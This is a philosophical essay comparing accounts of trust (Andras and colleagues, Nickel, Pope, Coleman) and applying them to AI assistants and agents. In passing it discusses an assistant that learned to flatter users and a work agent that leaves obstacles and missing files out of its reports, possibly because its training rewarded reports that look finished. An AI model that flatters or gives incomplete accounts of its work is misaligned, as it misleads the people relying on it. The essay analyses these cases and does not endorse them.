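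The systems are good at other tasks. The assistant can cheer up a nervous speaker, the shopping agent can deliver a decent coat by Friday, and the work agent can add up the files it has. If trust is limited to these tasks, a user could trust the systems under three of the definitions, as long as the strategic account allows her to count on a company's incentives. Followers of Baier would still say that she only relies on the systems. The remaining disagreement is about motive, and there are three proposals for resolving it.

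### Moral trust as a shortcut

Andras and colleagues divide trust into levels. *Inductive trust* comes from experience, so a person expects a machine to behave as it has before, or as someone she trusts has told her it will. *Social trust* applies when the other party has its own goals, so she has to work out what it will do to further them. *Moral trust* rests on shared values and a shared sense of rights and obligations. She expects the other party to treat her better than payment or some other benefit would explain.

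The driver has inductive trust in her navigation app, the level that Andras and colleagues think people usually mean when they discuss trust in machines. The man with the shopping agent needs social trust, because he and the provider want different things. On this scheme, the driver and a follower of Baier are describing different levels of trust, so they needn't disagree.

The levels are connected by how much calculation they save the trustor. Social trust takes the most, since she has to compare the likely results of everything she could do. With inductive trust, she avoids this by assuming that the same thing will happen again, and with moral trust, by assuming that everyone follows the same rules. Andras and colleagues take the idea about moral trust from the game theorist Ken Binmore, who holds that ethics arose from "nature's attempt to solve certain equilibrium-selection problems".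 An equilibrium is a situation in which nobody gains by changing their behavior alone. The customer in Lisbon and her Sunday driver have at least two equilibria. She can pay in advance each week while he turns up, or she can never pay because she expects him not to come. If both believe that people should keep their word, they can settle on the better arrangement without calculating how much the driver values next week's fare.

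This also explains why the levels suit different conditions. People internalize moral norms, so moral trust changes slowly. Social trust rests on external rules that people can change quickly, so it is less stable but more useful when circumstances keep changing.

A moral philosopher can reply that a shortcut for calculation is not enough for trust. Suppose the traveler had a perfect forecasting machine and learned from it that her neighbor would feed the cat. She would have nothing left to calculate, so the shortcut would be useless to her. But she might still be hurt to learn that he was doing it only for the bottle of port she usually brings home, because she wanted something from him besides an accurate forecast made with little effort.

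The proposal also has trouble with cases in which the shortcut and the calculation disagree. Andras and colleagues say that moral trust can override strategic concerns. But if moral trust is only a quick way of estimating what strategy recommends, a careful calculation that gives a different answer should correct it. If moral trust should sometimes prevail anyway, its authority must come from something other than the calculation.

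Defenders can reply that following a rule can benefit a person in the long run even when it leaves them worse off in a particular case, because someone who recalculates every promise is hard to rely on. This explains why the rule can override a calculation of gain, but it still justifies trust by its benefits, which is what the philosopher objected to. The better reply is that Binmore's claim is about where moral trust came from. Hunger evolved because bodies need energy, but a hungry person wants food and may know nothing about calories. Similarly, moral trust could have a strategic origin and still be about goodwill or obligation. On this reading, however, the levels explain why people have moral trust without showing that it is the same thing as strategic trust.

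AI adds a further difficulty, because the shortcut works only if the other party really follows the shared norms. Andras and colleagues hope that machines could learn human norms by observing and interacting with people, and come to uphold them as a child upholds the system it grew up in. But learning from people doesn't guarantee that result, since the flattering assistant learned to flatter people from their reactions.

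### What the word is needed to explain

Philip Nickel holds a moral theory of trust, but his *Being Pragmatic about Trust* (2017) argues that less demanding accounts have an advantage. In his version of the trust game, Francesca can give George $20, which he will turn into $80, and George decides whether to return any of it. She gives him the money because she thinks he sees her as an enemy and likes to keep his enemies close. Researchers who study cooperation would say that she trusts him, but most philosophers would disagree because she expects cunning from him rather than goodwill or the fulfilment of an obligation.

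Nickel proposes judging accounts of trust partly by what they explain. Following Russell Hardin, he thinks an account should show that trust arises from people's main concerns and interests and helps explain how cooperative practices and institutions begin and survive. He argues that if the concept did neither, it could hardly be as important to understanding society as people assume.

His main example is the French explorer La Salle's arrival at an Illinois settlement, as told by the historian Francis Parkman. La Salle's men drifted into the camp in eight canoes, weapons in hand. They landed without making any sign of friendship, since the Illinois might have taken one for fear. Two chiefs held out a calumet, a ceremonial pipe, and La Salle showed one of his own. Soon the French were sitting in the camp while their hosts put food into their mouths. Either side could have killed the other,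 and they had almost no customs in common.

An account of trust that requires optimism about the other side's goodwill, or a belief in its trustworthiness, faces a dilemma in this case. If its supporters deny that the two sides trusted each other, they cannot use trust to explain any cooperation that followed. If they say that the two sides did trust each other, they must assume that armed strangers had favourable expectations of each other, which nothing in the story supports and which would have been unreasonable anyway. Nickel thinks that goodwill makes no difference to whether such a meeting leads to stable cooperation, so an account that requires it makes a distinction that the explanation does not need.

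Nickel also doubts the intuitions on the other side. He points out that the same Dutch verb can translate both "I trust x" and "I rely on x", although English speakers may feel that trusting someone is obviously more than relying on them.

However, Nickel thinks the argument may favor accounts on which the trustor expects the other party to become more reliable *because* she is relying on them, so he does not conclude that any reliance counts as trust. Jones's later theory is of this kind. But to fit the explorers, the other party's reasons must include worries about reputation or punishment, and Jones deliberately excluded fear. Even an account that allowed those reasons would not count the driver as trusting the navigation app, which calculates the same route whether or not anyone is counting on it. Nickel would call the driver's attitude confidence, since it rests on solid information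 about how the app performs. An account designed to explain cooperation therefore has the same result as Baier's for the app but a different result for Francesca.

The most serious objection is that the explanation doesn't need the word *trust*. A historian could say that the French and the Illinois were disposed to rely on each other, describe why, and leave nothing out. Nickel admits that this explanation would still be available, but complains that *trust* would not appear in it. This matters only to someone who already expects trust to explain such meetings.

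Motives may also explain more than he allows. If Francesca is right about George, he will stop returning her money once he learns that she was never his enemy, while a friend would have no such reason to stop. The two arrangements might begin in the same way, so a researcher who wanted to know how long cooperation lasts would have to ask about motives.

Nickel concedes that his argument is not decisive. Doctors can settle what "arthritis" means because the public lets them, but no discipline has that authority over "trust", which is also a moral and political word. He offers explanatory usefulness as one consideration among several.

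### Several forms of trust

Pluralists respond that trust has no single form. *The Conditions of Trust* (Pope, 2024) argues that every attempt to define it by one set of necessary and sufficient conditions runs into counterexamples, often from an equally plausible rival definition. The philosopher Tom Simpson suggests that this is because people have always needed to rely on one another's cooperation in raising children, trading and acting together, and the basic notion of trust acquired different additions in each setting.

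Pluralists need a way to tell the forms of trust apart. Pope considers sorting them by the trustor's attitude, the trustor's vulnerability, who the parties are, or what the trustor hopes to get, and finds problems with each. Rejecting vulnerability is surprising, since so many definitions require it. In Pope's counterexample, Sam trusts Kate to bring food to a picnic but, out of generosity, brings enough for everyone, so he loses little if she forgets.

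Pope prefers to sort forms of trust by the conditions on which people give it. Two patients may both want the same doctor's expert reading of their test results. One trusts her because she cares about her patients, and the other because she is good at her job. On Pope's view, these are different forms of trust and both are genuine. They belong together because each disposes a patient to rely on the doctor, and such dispositions make cooperation possible. Pope also concludes that people can trust AI, and that the more pressing question is whether they should.

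Pluralism is more than a single undemanding definition on which trust is whatever disposes people to rely, because the forms of trust can share that function and still differ in nature. Coins, banknotes and bank balances are all money because people pay with them, but someone who wants to detect forgeries still needs to know which kind he is looking at. If a shared function makes them all trust, however, pluralists have to explain why habit, laziness and a lack of alternatives, which also dispose people to rely on things, are not forms of trust.

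A stronger objection is that pluralism can't settle a disagreement about whether someone has broken another person's trust. Pope describes a patient who learns that her dentist despises his patients, although he works hard because he loves dentistry and needs the money. She feels that he has broken her trust, but he can answer that he has always been trustworthy about dental care. A pluralist can explain that they have different forms of trust in mind, but they probably knew that already, and the explanation doesn't tell the patient whether she was entitled to expect any regard from him.

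Pope accepts this limit. His view, which he calls pragmatic pluralism, describes how people trust, and even sexist or abusive forms of trust count if they dispose people to rely. Deciding which conditions are appropriate takes a separate moral argument. The manager whose work agent hid a missing file is in the same position as the patient. Under pluralism, she can say that she trusted the agent to do sums or to be candid with her, but pluralism doesn't settle which of these the vendor owed her.

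### Do the definitions answer different questions?

Much of the conflict disappears if each account answers a different question. The moral account is about when trust is *fitting*, meaning when it is appropriate to have expectations of the other party that they could betray. The non-hostile-conduct account helps explain why people cooperate with strangers, and the strategic account identifies when people benefit from relying on someone. The best-interest definition fits this division least well. It sets a standard for anyone who acts on another person's behalf, but leaves open whether they must meet it out of loyalty or for money.

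The manager can ask all these questions about her agent without contradicting herself. Suppose the agent meets an obstacle in one task out of ten and mentions six out of ten obstacles. Of 100 tasks, 94 come back without a warning, and four of those have hidden gaps. If a complete report saves her €50 and a hidden gap costs her €500, Coleman's condition requires a 91 percent chance that a report without a warning is complete. The chance is 96 percent, so she gains on average by relying on these reports. If the agent never mentioned obstacles, the chance would drop to 90 percent, and she would do better not to rely on its reports without checking them.

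The agent's 96 percent record doesn't establish whether trust is fitting. A human colleague with the same record would be equally reliable, but he would owe her an explanation for each of the four files he kept quiet about. The record also doesn't show why the office cooperates with the agent, since her staff may use it because she told them to. Problems arise when someone takes an answer to one question as an answer to another, as when a vendor shows that relying on its agent is worthwhile and advertises that customers can trust it to be open with them.

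Some real disagreement remains. Baier and Hardin both meant to say what trust is, and they can't both be right about whether relying on a person who behaves well only to keep a profitable relationship going counts as trust. Viehoff suggests choosing the most useful concept, which would settle what to call such cases, but people with different purposes may choose different concepts.

The questions also depend on one another, because motives are evidence of what someone will do when circumstances change. OpenAI's added instructions reduce the omissions in Codex. If an agent leaves out obstacles only because nobody asked it to list them, such instructions may be all the manager needs. But if its training taught it that reports that look finished win approval, it might list the kinds of obstacle the instructions mention and leave out the kinds their author didn't think of. So even a manager who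 cares only about whether relying on her agent benefits her has a reason to find out what it learned to aim at.
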